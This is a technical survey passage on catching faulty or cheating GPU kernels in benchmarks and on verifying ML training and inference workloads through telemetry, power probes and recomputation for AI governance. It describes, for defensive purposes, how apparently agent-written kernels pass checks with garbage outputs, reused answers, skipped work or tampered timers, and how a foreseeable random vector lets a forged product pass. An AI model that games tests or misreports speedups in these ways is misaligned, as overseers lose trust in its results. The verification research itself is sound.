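The tests can also be faulty. Agarwal and colleagues describe ten measurement mistakes they made over 19 experiments. In one, the harness gave the reference and the new kernel different random weights, so three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. Running a hand-written kernel known to be correct through the whole system revealed four of the ten mistakes. The first draft of their own benchmark of recommender-system kernels included a task whose largest output was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. A benchmark's designer can find such tasks by submitting a kernel that returns only zeros and checking whether it passes.

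### Wafer's kernel and the determinism test

Running a kernel twice on the same input and comparing the outputs requires neither a tolerance nor a reference. Wafer adopted this test after its agent produced the kernel with the apparent 104-fold speedup. That kernel fused a linear layer, dropout (which randomly sets values to zero during training) and a softmax for AMD's MI300X. It requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory per block of threads, 256 more than the chip allows. The older version of AMD's software launched it anyway, and the kernel used uninitialised memory and returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

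The garbage passed because the softmax spread each row's total over 16,384 entries. The correct values were around 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001.

The kernel's speed made Wafer's team suspicious. The multiplication needs 69 billion FLOPs, so finishing in 0.020 milliseconds would require 3.4 quadrillion per second, about 21 times AMD's listed peak for 32-bit arithmetic. (Wafer says roughly 1,000 times, which appears to be a mistake.) The kernel still passed when the team reran its existing checks, but it crashed on a newer version of AMD's software, which rejects oversized memory requests.

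The new check runs the kernel several times with the same inputs and random seed and requires every bit of the output to match. The garbage changes from run to run, so the kernel fails even on the older software. Wafer also clears PyTorch's cached memory between runs, since leftover data could otherwise make the garbage the same each time.

A kernel that makes the same error on every run, such as the chunked softmax, passes this test. Alpay and Başaran (2026) showed this in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* by adding a repeatable fault to an attention kernel. Separate runs produced identical outputs, but the error against a reference calculation rose from 0.002 to 0.22.

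Some correct kernels fail a test that requires identical bits on every run. If many threads add numbers to the same memory location, the order of the additions varies between runs, and so do the last digits of the sum. In Alpay and Başaran's measurements, the outputs of one such kernel differed by about 0.0035% between runs. A harness can avoid this false alarm by also running the reference several times and requiring identical bits only if the reference's outputs are identical.

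The table shows how the tests would handle four faulty outputs. Most entries follow from the descriptions of the kernels, not from published test results.

| Test | All zeros | Softmax that wrote 0.3% of its output | Chunked softmax | Wafer's kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark's tolerance | Passes on four tasks | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Minimum running time | Depends on the speed | Fails | Passes | Fails |
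| Relative error | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| Fraction written | Fails | Fails | Passes | Probably passes |
| Rows sum to 1 | Fails on softmax | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| Identical repeat runs | Passes | Unclear | Passes | Fails |

### Freivalds' check for matrix products

For a large matrix multiplication, calculating the reference output again for every test can take a lot of time. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check in 1977. To test whether a claimed output *C* equals *AB*:

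1. Choose a random vector *x*, setting each entry to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *x*, then multiply *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Bx*).
3. Multiply *C* by *x*.
4. Reject *C* if the two vectors differ. Otherwise, repeat with a new *x*.

One test of a kernel that multiplies matrices *A* and *B* compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, where *C* is the kernel's output and *x* is a vector. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), the correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). If the kernel returns (4, 4) and (10, 9) instead, the test rejects the output when *x* = (1, 1), because *Bx* is (2, 3) and *A*(*Bx*) is (8, 18), but *Cx* is (8, 19). When *x* = (1, 0), *A*(*Bx*) and *Cx* are both (4, 10), so the test misses the error.

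A wrong product passes each attempt with a probability of at most one half. To see why, let *D* be the difference between *C* and *AB*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. With the other entries of *x* fixed, changing *x*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry *i* of *Dx*, so at most one of the two choices makes that entry zero. After *k* independent attempts, the probability of missing the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 0.4% for eight attempts and less than one in a million for twenty.

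The check is fast because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. For *n* × *n* matrices, each attempt takes about 6*n*² FLOPs, compared with 2*n*³ for the full product. For the NKIBench multiplication that takes 515 GFLOP, each attempt takes 0.27 GFLOP, so twenty attempts would add about 1% to the arithmetic.

On a real chip, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even if the product is correct. Alpay and Başaran use random vectors of ordinary decimal numbers, collected as the columns of a matrix *X*, and calculate

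residual = max |*A*(*BX*) − *CX*| / max |*CX*|

The limit is three times the largest residual measured for products known to be correct. On NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, correct products in FP16, a common 16-bit format, had residuals of about 0.0002, so the limit was 0.0006. A product calculated in FP8 had a residual of 0.0016 and failed, so the check can also detect an unapproved drop in precision. An FP16 product with one deliberately flipped bit had a residual of 0.0020 and also failed.

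The limit has to match the format, though. Correct BF16 products had residuals of up to 0.0018, which would put the limit at about 0.005. An error as large as the one caused by that flipped bit could then pass. With rounding, the 2⁻ᵏ guarantee applies only to errors large enough to exceed the limit.

The timing of the random vector draw also matters. If the program has access to *x* before it returns its output, it can return *C* = *AB* + *E* with an error *E* for which *Ex* is zero. Alpay and Başaran built such an output with an error half as large as the correct product, and it passed the check. It failed once they derived the vector from a hash of the output. A harness that keeps its random numbers secret can instead draw the vector after the kernel has returned its output.

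Freivalds' check works because matrix multiplication is linear, so (*AB*)*x* equals *A*(*Bx*). A non-linear step breaks this equality. If a row of *AB* is (3, −2) and *x* is (1, 1), applying ReLU to the row first gives 3 + 0 = 3, while multiplying by *x* first gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The checker would therefore have to calculate the whole matrix to find the right answer for even one vector. The check can handle an added bias, but many benchmark tasks fuse a multiplication with ReLU, GELU or softmax, and the fused kernel never writes the plain product to main memory for the checker to test.

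Attention consists of two matrix products with a softmax between them. Alpay and Başaran check the products separately, test whether the softmax rows sum to 1, and compare the output with a 32-bit reference calculation on a smaller problem. The reference calculation is essential because many wrong rows also sum to 1.

### Changing the inputs and shapes

Ouyang and colleagues found that five random inputs catch most ordinary bugs, and more inputs of the same kind add very little. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 CUDA kernels from three public collections. Five random inputs exposed failures in 177 kernels, and 32 random inputs exposed failures in 179. Using 32 inputs with boundary values, such as zeros and very large numbers, exposed failures in 309.

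Their full suite, which varies the values, number formats and memory layout, found failures in 692 kernels, but this number overstates the problem. Of the 548 kernels that had passed all five random inputs, 136 failed on 32-bit inputs and another 362 failed only on 16-bit inputs. All but three of those 362 failed because they could not run in a 16-bit format, which most of their publishers had never promised to support. The fairer figure is therefore 136 of 548, or 25%. Some of those failures are also minor. For example, one program overwrote the negative numbers in its own input, which a test cannot detect if its inputs are never negative.

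A demanding suite can also reject good kernels. On a separate set with ten planted bugs and 16 correct kernels, all eleven test strategies caught every bug. The full suite flagged seven of the correct kernels, all on numbers close to overflow, while testing with five random inputs flagged none. A version of the suite that chooses tests based on risky patterns in the source code flagged two. On the 838 CUDA kernels, that version found failures in the same 692 as the full suite, with 26% less computing time.

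Testing with new input values catches different shortcuts than testing with new input shapes. The ReLU program in *KernelBench-Verified* that returned its input unchanged did so only at the benchmark's own shape, so a test with a new shape would have run its real ReLU code and missed the shortcut. Negative inputs at the original shape expose it. New shapes help catch programs that store an answer or assume fixed dimensions, but a kernel that works only at the specified shape isn't faulty unless the task requires it to handle others.

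*KernelMutate* describes a program for the image-recognition network MobileNet that passed 24 numerical tests while running only PyTorch's own layers. When Li and colleagues called the program's custom function directly, it returned a tensor of the wrong shape. A profile listing the kernels launched during the original tests would have shown that the custom kernel never ran.

### The contract-grade verifier

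*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, August 2026) combines many such tests and applies them to 2,638 Triton kernels that had already passed a system's own checks. The kernels come from the training data that Liu, Xu and colleagues released with *Dr. Kernel*. Ten of the verifier's twelve tests apply to these kernels. The tests cover unusual values, new shapes, three number formats, repeated runs, and inputs that contain infinities or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result).

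At least one test failed for 62.1% of the kernels. Shah and Shrestha emphasise a lower figure, 39.5% (1,043 kernels), which counts only failures that no choice of tolerance could excuse:

| Failure | Kernels |
| --- | --- |
| Replaces a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number, or otherwise mishandles it | 868 |
| Gives different outputs in repeated runs | 126 |
| Doesn't run, for a reason other than a known compiler or sandbox problem | 62 |
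| Reuses the same output memory in separate calls | 25 |
| Causes a CUDA error during the tests | 16 |

Some kernels appear in more than one row. Without the NaN and infinity test, the share drops from 39.5% to 8.7%, so the headline result mainly reflects how kernels handle these values. Mishandling NaNs is a real defect in a replacement for a PyTorch operation, because engineers use them to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but it is poor evidence of skipped work. The ordinary maximum instruction on an NVIDIA GPU returns the other input if one is NaN, so a ReLU kernel that uses it turns NaN into 0 while doing all its intended arithmetic. For checking a speedup, 8.7% is the more relevant figure, though it still includes kernels that weren't written to avoid work.

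In one of the reused-memory cases, a matrix multiplication returned the same block of memory in every call, so a later call could overwrite an earlier result. Shah and Shrestha attribute its recorded speedup of 4.04 times to this reuse.

The researchers used several controls to test whether the verifier was just too strict. It rejected all nineteen kernels that they had broken on purpose and accepted seven of their own that they knew to be correct. They also added small, controlled errors to correct outputs and confirmed that each threshold lay between normal rounding and a real mistake, although one had only a narrow margin. To compare the verifier with the usual test, they wrote their own version of KernelBench's check, which agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels. Their version accepted 1,487 of the kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier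 accepted.

The control with seven correct kernels is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because Shah and Shrestha had used six of them to set the thresholds. Even seven independent passes would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 35%. Their manual review of 31 kernels that KernelBench's check had accepted and the verifier had rejected is more informative. Sixteen were clearly broken, eight were wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and seven were outside the scope of the test.

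The results also depend on where the kernels come from. In a sample of 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana's archive, 20.2% failed a test unrelated to number formats, mostly because they did not work with new input shapes. Only one kernel gave wrong values on ordinary inputs.

### Useless work and the noise test

A kernel can execute the required number of FLOPs without using the results. This can happen by accident when a multiplication overwrites its running total instead of adding to it. A program could also do it deliberately by multiplying dummy numbers and getting its output from somewhere else.

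To expose useless work, a checker can change an intermediate result and see whether the final output changes. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, use this method to find out whether a program depends on a forbidden library call:

1. Run the program normally and record its library calls.
2. Select the calls that do a substantial share of the work and that the task's rules forbid.
3. Run the program again with the same inputs and weights, but replace the results of those calls with random noise of similar size.
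4. Compare the final outputs. If any value changes by more than 0.1%, the program depends on the forbidden work.

The same idea could test a custom kernel. If replacing the kernel's result with noise doesn't affect the program's output, the kernel's work was useless, however busy it kept the chip. Unlike a profile, this test would expose programs that run a custom kernel and discard the result. Finding useless arithmetic inside a single kernel is harder, because the checker would have to modify the kernel's code to insert the noise. The measure can also exaggerate tiny changes if the normal output is close to zero.

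*KernelAudit* separately checks whether the output is correct, whether the program did the work in a permitted way, and whether the timer covered all of the work. Li and colleagues applied it to 716 kernel records from seven collections and compared the results with those of six existing validators. The audit was inconclusive for 147 records. Excluding those, between 52% and 67% of the kernels that each validator had accepted failed the audit. Each validator had also rejected between 5% and 12% of the 172 kernels that passed the audit.

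Most of the failures were for using a library where the audit required a custom kernel. Li and colleagues set this strict rule themselves, and the original tasks often didn't include it. Two reviewers who didn't know the audit's decisions labeled 120 of the records, allowing library calls that the program openly declared. Judged by their labels, the audit caught about 96% of the faulty kernels but also failed about 37% of the good ones. The 52–67% figure therefore depends heavily on what the rules allow.

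The audit found no timing violations, but it can miss them. In a test with known cheats, it caught both programs that altered the timer but missed the one that hid work on another stream. Among the twelve test programs with wrong outputs, it missed one that reused an old answer and one that worked only at a particular shape.

A simpler defence against useless work in a matrix multiplication is for the harness to give the kernel new random inputs in every timed run and apply Freivalds' check to that run's output. A stored answer would be wrong, so the program has to calculate the product somewhere to produce the right one. A profile of the whole device, together with a timer that waits for all streams, then shows where and when the calculation took place.

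### Separating the measurement from the measured code

These tests are reliable only if the submitted code can't change the measurement. In a simple harness, the kernel's Python wrapper runs in the same process as the timer, the reference implementation and the function that compares outputs. Code in that process can replace any of them, by accident or on purpose. More checks in the same process help only until the submitted code alters them too.

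Benchmark designers therefore run tests in separate processes and check the timer. Gao and colleagues run each operation in a new process so that leftovers from one test can't affect the next. Lin and colleagues also run each submission in its own process. Their harness checks the memory addresses of the timing functions to detect replacements, and it moves the input data by 256 bytes before each run so that a program can't use the data's address to look up a stored answer. *KernelAudit* records which timing functions are in place before it loads the submitted code.

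A stricter design leaves as little as possible within the submitted code's reach:

1. A controlling process keeps the reference implementation, the random seeds and the scores. It generates the inputs.
2. A separate worker process with limited permissions loads the submitted code. It receives the inputs but never the expected outputs.
3. The controller starts the profiler and saves its files where the worker can't change them.
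4. When the worker has finished, the controller copies the output, draws the random vectors for Freivalds' check and runs the other numerical tests.
5. The controller ends the worker process and starts a new one for the next submission.

Some profilers work partly inside the program they measure, so they aren't fully separate from it. Nsight Compute, for example, loads its own library into the program's process. The controller should therefore take at least one independent measurement, such as timing a few thousand runs with its own clock. If the profiler reports 0.5 milliseconds per run but 2,000 runs take ten seconds instead of one, delays between runs may explain the gap, or the profiler may have missed some of the work.

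Process isolation also depends on the operating system and drivers being trustworthy. Alpay and Başaran point out that software checks fail if an attacker controls the computer that runs them. They recommend adding a hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip that can sign statements about the system with a secret key. A benchmark operator who owns the machine has little need for this, but it is central when the party under inspection owns the machine.

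However, profiling can be harder under confidential computing, a hardware mode that protects a program and its data from the computer's owner. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA disables kernel profiling in this mode and restricts precise timers on the GPU, because timing can leak information about the protected program. CUDA's usual timing function can return negative values. Some of the study's more detailed timings required a debug mode, which adds overhead. The study also found that earlier programs could leave a GPU in an abnormal state, in which it reported 100% utilisation at reduced throughput. Rebooting between runs prevented this.

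## Verifying whole machine-learning workloads from profiles and telemetry

Someone checking a single kernel knows its operation and tensor shapes, so they can calculate the required work exactly. A whole job, such as training a language model, launches millions of kernels on many chips over days or weeks, and the verifier (the party checking the job) often knows only what the machine's owner has declared. The verifier may want to confirm how much compute the job used, whether it was training or inference (running a finished model), or which model it ran.

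Profiling every kernel in a whole machine-learning workload is rarely practical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one monitoring system that reads counters through Nsight Compute adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a month of work would take over a year. Verifiers therefore rely mostly on telemetry, such as readings of power draw, temperature and memory use, which a chip can report continuously with almost no slowdown. They can also profile a few steps in detail.

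| Claim | Signals that bear on it | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The job used the reported compute | Chip-hours, FLOP counters, energy | Utilisation, number format, and whether the work belonged to the declared job |
| It was training, or inference | Optimiser kernels, the rhythm of the power draw, memory use, traffic between chips | Which model it was and what data it used |
| It ran the declared model | Kernel names, matrix shapes, memory use, power signature | The values of the weights |

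### Accounting for a training run's compute

The verifier can estimate a run's FLOPs from the model. For each token of training text, the forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many FLOPs. This gives

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so this took about 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists 5.76 × 10²³, which is 2% less.

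The hardware gives a separate estimate:

FLOPs done = chips × hours × peak FLOPs per hour × utilisation

Suppose a company declares that it trained Chinchilla on 1,000 H100s in 20 days, or 480,000 chip-hours. With the H100's peak rounded to 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, the chips could have done 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOPs at full speed. The declared run therefore needs a utilisation of 34%, measured as MFU (the share of peak FLOPs spent on computation the model requires). The table shows what follows if the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, a range assumed for illustration.

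| Utilisation | FLOPs done | Left over after the declared run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5.18 × 10²³ | None (12% too little) |
| 34% | 5.88 × 10²³ | None |
| 40% | 6.91 × 10²³ | 1.03 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 8.64 × 10²³ | 2.76 × 10²³ |

The declaration fits the range, but so does the same run plus 2.76 × 10²³ FLOPs of other work, which is 88% of what Shavit lists for training GPT-3. If the verifier repeats some of the training steps on a similar cluster and narrows the range to 32–36%, at most 3.4 × 10²² FLOPs remain unexplained, or 6% of the declared run. It would help a lot to be able to predict the best utilisation a given workload can reach on a given cluster, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among unsolved research problems.

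Number formats can widen the range of estimates further. An A100's peak is 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion in 16-bit and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so the same chip-hours could cover 32 times as many operations on 8-bit integers as in 32-bit arithmetic. The formula for the model also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, and for a mixture-of-experts model it should count only the parameters that each token uses.

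Trusted FLOP counters would replace the assumed utilisation with a measurement. The measured count could still be one third above the estimate for an honestly reported workload, because many training programs save memory by running the forward pass twice, which raises the executed FLOPs from 6 to 8 per parameter and token.

A power meter offers another check because every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules on A100s, depending mainly on the number format. They calculate that, if the owner isn't cooperating, a power record alone may fail to rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they measure capacity in 16-bit operations, and 8-bit operations run faster. This is an upper bound,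 and the true limit is at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when they applied every extra restriction they considered, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work. If that figure carried over to the H100s in the Chinchilla example, it would still leave room for 10²³ undeclared FLOPs, about a sixth of the declared run.

### What kernel names and time shares reveal

None of these totals identifies the job. A list of kernels is much better for this, as Agarwal and colleagues' profiles of seven workloads show. To find out how much of a real job's running time a faster custom kernel could affect, they sorted the kernels by how well existing libraries handle them. The last column below is the remainder, which includes copies and data layout changes.

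| Workload | Library kernels for matrices, attention and convolution | Elementwise, normalisation, softmax, reduction and embedding kernels | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 19.5% |
| DLRM, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 4.4% |
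| DLRM, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-50, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | 17.1% |
| ResNet-50, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 15.7% |

The kind of model is easy to recognise from the operations that take the most time. Matrix multiplication takes most of the time in the two language models, and in the 70-billion-parameter one, four kernels from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library take 82.8% of the running time. DLRM, a recommender system, mainly looks up stored vectors, and one kernel with "EmbeddingBag" in its name takes 37.4% of its inference time. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, batch normalisation takes 44.5% of a training step.

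These broad shares are less useful for telling training from inference, because the remainder is much larger in training than in inference for Qwen and DLRM but slightly smaller for ResNet-50. Individual kernel names are better evidence. Qwen's training run spent 18.2% of its time on the optimiser step, which updates the weights and has no role in inference.

Even that share depends on how many tokens each step processes. The optimiser step took 56 milliseconds of a full training step that lasted about 0.31 seconds. With ten times as many tokens per step, which large runs may well use, the optimiser's share would have dropped to about 2%. A verifier should therefore check whether optimiser kernels appear at all, and profile long enough to include at least one full step.

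The verifier can test a claim about the model by calculating each layer's matrix shapes and FLOPs from the declared architecture and comparing them with the profile. A match supports the declared size and design but gives almost no evidence about the weights, because a fine-tuned copy of the model launches the same kernels on the same shapes. Kernel names also become less informative as more developers use custom kernels that fuse many operations.

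### Recognising workloads from telemetry

Machine-learning classifiers can recognise many jobs without kernel names. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides data from 3,430 labelled training jobs on a research cluster with NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each example covers about 60 seconds of seven measurements, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the GPU was. The task is to identify which of 26 neural-network architectures was running.

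Their best classifier reduced each example to 28 numbers that describe how the seven readings vary together. It then used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. It was right 93% of the time on examples from the middle of a job, but only 82% on examples from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first minute is harder because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

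The 93% figure applies only to the 26 architectures in the training data, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one. It may also be too high for new jobs of a known type, because recordings from the same job may have ended up in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings. Every job was a training job, so the dataset can't help distinguish training from inference.

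Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded nine standard readings once a second. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and training that the researchers had disguised. A random forest classified 30-second windows as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy.

The classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on ordinary workloads that were not in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left one type of GPU out of the training data, accuracy on that type was at least 99.4%. The second test is probably easier because the classifier had been trained on many of the same workloads running on other GPUs. Variety in the training data matters a lot, since classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

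The classifier also flagged 3.06% of the windows that weren't training. Each GPU produces 2,880 windows a day, so a GPU that only ran inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day if errors were spread evenly. A verifier could require many flagged windows in a row, but errors probably cluster, because a workload that resembles training in one window will still resemble it hours later.

#### Current and power measured from outside

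Rahman and Tajdari's readings come from the GPU's software interface, which the owner may control. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a current probe clamped around the power cable of an H200. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

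The optimiser step was again the clearest sign of training. Memory bandwidth limits that step, so the GPU draws current differently than when it multiplies matrices. But every training recording contained at least one complete update. The verifier would need longer recordings for a job with training steps longer than five seconds.

Classifiers like these need examples of training workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier records a signature of each approved workload, such as inference with a particular model on 128 H100s, and later checks that the chips' activity matches. A signature probably wouldn't reveal the subject matter, since questions about sport and cybersecurity produce almost the same sensor readings. That protects confidential data, but it also means the verifier can't tell from a signature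 what a model is being used for.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was idling and two phases of inference (reading prompts and generating text). A model fitted only to this work flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with inference, after a median of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

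One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the observed rate held for every GPU in a cluster of 1,000, the verifier would receive about 2,700 false alarms a day. An alarm also indicates only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. Leaving idling out of the model but including it when setting the alarm threshold was a subtler mistake. It raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and the monitor also raised no alarms during declared inference and idling. A verifier can detect this failure by running a known training job, of which the faulty monitor flagged 0.17% and the working one flagged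 100%. The recordings must also cover several days, because a monitor using short recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days.

*ShadowScope* (2025) proposes a hardware unit inside the GPU that would make a similar comparison, checking samples of the performance counters against a trusted run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training steps in the power draw of an entire data centre. Its traces are simulated, so it shows only that detection might be possible with a real meter.

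#### Network traffic

Training on many chips produces distinctive traffic because the chips have to exchange gradients at every step. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised multi-GPU training runs, which they attribute partly to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. None of their nine readings measures NVLink directly, so the classifier must have relied on the traffic's effects on something else, such as power or memory activity.

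This traffic stays inside the cluster. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an outside observer would see only modest, occasional transfers such as dataset downloads. Using network traffic as evidence therefore requires equipment inside the data centre.

### Checking declared work by repeating it

Telemetry can't confirm which weights a job used or produced. To establish that, the verifier has to tie the declared model to what was actually in the chips' memory. Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early and detailed plan for doing this. It has three parts:

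- Firmware on each chip saves a hash of the model weights in its memory at random times. A hash is a short code that practically no other data would produce.
- The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, the order of its data and copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints).
- Governments keep a register of who owns each AI chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random and read their hashes.

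The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, Shavit's projection for a Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters. To finish in 30 days at full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If chips save a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence of the run with probability *q* = 0.038 × 0.95 = 0.036. To find at least one such chip with probability *p* = 0.9, inspectors need to check

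*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) ≈ 63 chips a month

or roughly 770 a year. Detecting the original Chinchilla run would take about 13,300 inspections a year, because it needs far fewer chips. At lower utilisation a run occupies more chips, which makes it easier to find.

#### Proof of learning

A hash is useful only if the verifier can find out how the weights behind it came about. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method that researchers had developed to show who trained a model. It relies on partial recomputation:

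1. The owner hands over hashes of the transcript, which prevents later changes to it.
2. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint *Wᵢ* and repeats the *k* training steps that lead to the later one, using the data listed in the transcript.
4. The segment passes if the result *W′ᵢ₊ₖ* is close enough to the reported weights: ‖*Wᵢ₊ₖ* − *W′ᵢ₊ₖ*‖ < *ε*.

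The margin *ε* is necessary because small differences in rounding make two honest runs drift apart. Keeping the segments short limits the drift.

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 60 of them, which uses about 6% of the original training compute. If 50 segments are false, the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 6%. Partial recomputation is therefore likely to expose a largely invented transcript but can easily miss a brief departure from the declared data.

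Shavit also notes that later researchers produced false transcripts that passed the original test, and he leaves a reliable version as an open problem. To protect trade secrets, he suggests rerunning the segments on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn whether the check passed but would not see the data or the weights.

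#### Proofs for inference

Inference takes less compute to repeat, since a verifier can rerun individual requests. Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need to rerun them, but the strongest proofs are slow. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that zkLLM, which proves an inference without revealing the model, needs 803 seconds after the inference to produce its proof. The paper's own method needs 0.1 seconds, and its proof takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it doesn't prove that the whole inference was correct.

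#### Undeclared work

Recomputing a declared job can't reveal an undeclared one, so Baker and colleagues separate verification into two goals. The verifier first confirms the declared work, for example by recomputing samples of it, and then checks that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. Compute accounting serves the second goal, and recomputation improves it by measuring utilisation, which the verifier would otherwise have to assume.

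Network records can link a data centre's traffic to its declared jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and that the owner later show which declared job produced it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that combines network taps, recomputation of random samples on isolated computers, resource accounting and physical monitoring.

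### Who owns the machine and who controls the meter

The same reading can be strong evidence in one setting and weak evidence in another.

| Setting | Owner of the machine | Who controls the meter | What must stay confidential | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator studies its own cluster | Operator | Operator | Users' data | Any counter, full profiles |
| A cloud provider checks a customer | Provider | Provider | The customer's model, data and code | Telemetry that doesn't expose their contents |
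| A customer checks a cloud provider | Provider | Provider | The provider's model and the customer's requests | Proofs of inference, recomputed samples |
| A regulator or another state checks an operator | Operator | The verifier for external sensors, the operator for on-chip counters | The operator's models, data and code | External sensors, network taps, trusted clusters, inspections |

The MIT dataset and *Minos* (2026) both belong in the first row. *Minos* groups GPU workloads by their power patterns to help operators manage power. On AMD's MI300X, for instance, inference with a Llama model causes power spikes throughout a run, while a physics program leaves the GPU nearly idle between short bursts. Nobody in this setting gains from a false reading, so ordinary accuracy figures are a fair guide.

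A cloud provider is nearly as well placed. It controls the host computer and can read the GPU's telemetry, while the customer controls only the software that runs on it. The need to protect customers' confidentiality limits the provider more than doubts about whether the measurements can be trusted. A detailed kernel profile would reveal the architecture of the customer's model, while power and temperature readings reveal little about it.

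The last row is the hardest because the party under inspection owns the hardware. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, distinguish four cases. In one, the verifier can trust neither the host computer nor the GPU. In another, it can trust only a protected environment on the host, and in a third, it can trust the whole host but not the GPU. In the fourth, the host and the GPU both use a vendor's secure mode, such as NVIDIA's confidential computing, which Monfared and colleagues don't consider fully trustworthy.

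Monfared and colleagues propose timed challenges for systems with no trusted part. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh problem, such as multiplying two random matrices, and measures how long a correct answer takes. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer arrives late. The verifier can check the product using random combinations of its rows and columns, much as in Freivalds' method. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use, not proofs, and a late answer does not identify the other work.

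### Large jobs and uncooperative owners

The case for coarse signals is strongest for the largest jobs. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the verifier can combine millions of readings and doesn't need any single one to be reliable. A cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s also draws about 10 megawatts, which is hard to overlook. Rahman and Tajdari argue that because training takes about three times as many FLOPs per token as inference with the same model, an owner can't make the two use the same energy for the same amount of text without giving up the weight updates. They conclude that the verifier has the structural advantage.

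However, other industrial sites also draw 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a load of that size doesn't identify a site as an AI data centre. The energy argument also requires the verifier to know how many tokens the job processed, which is usually part of what the owner declares.

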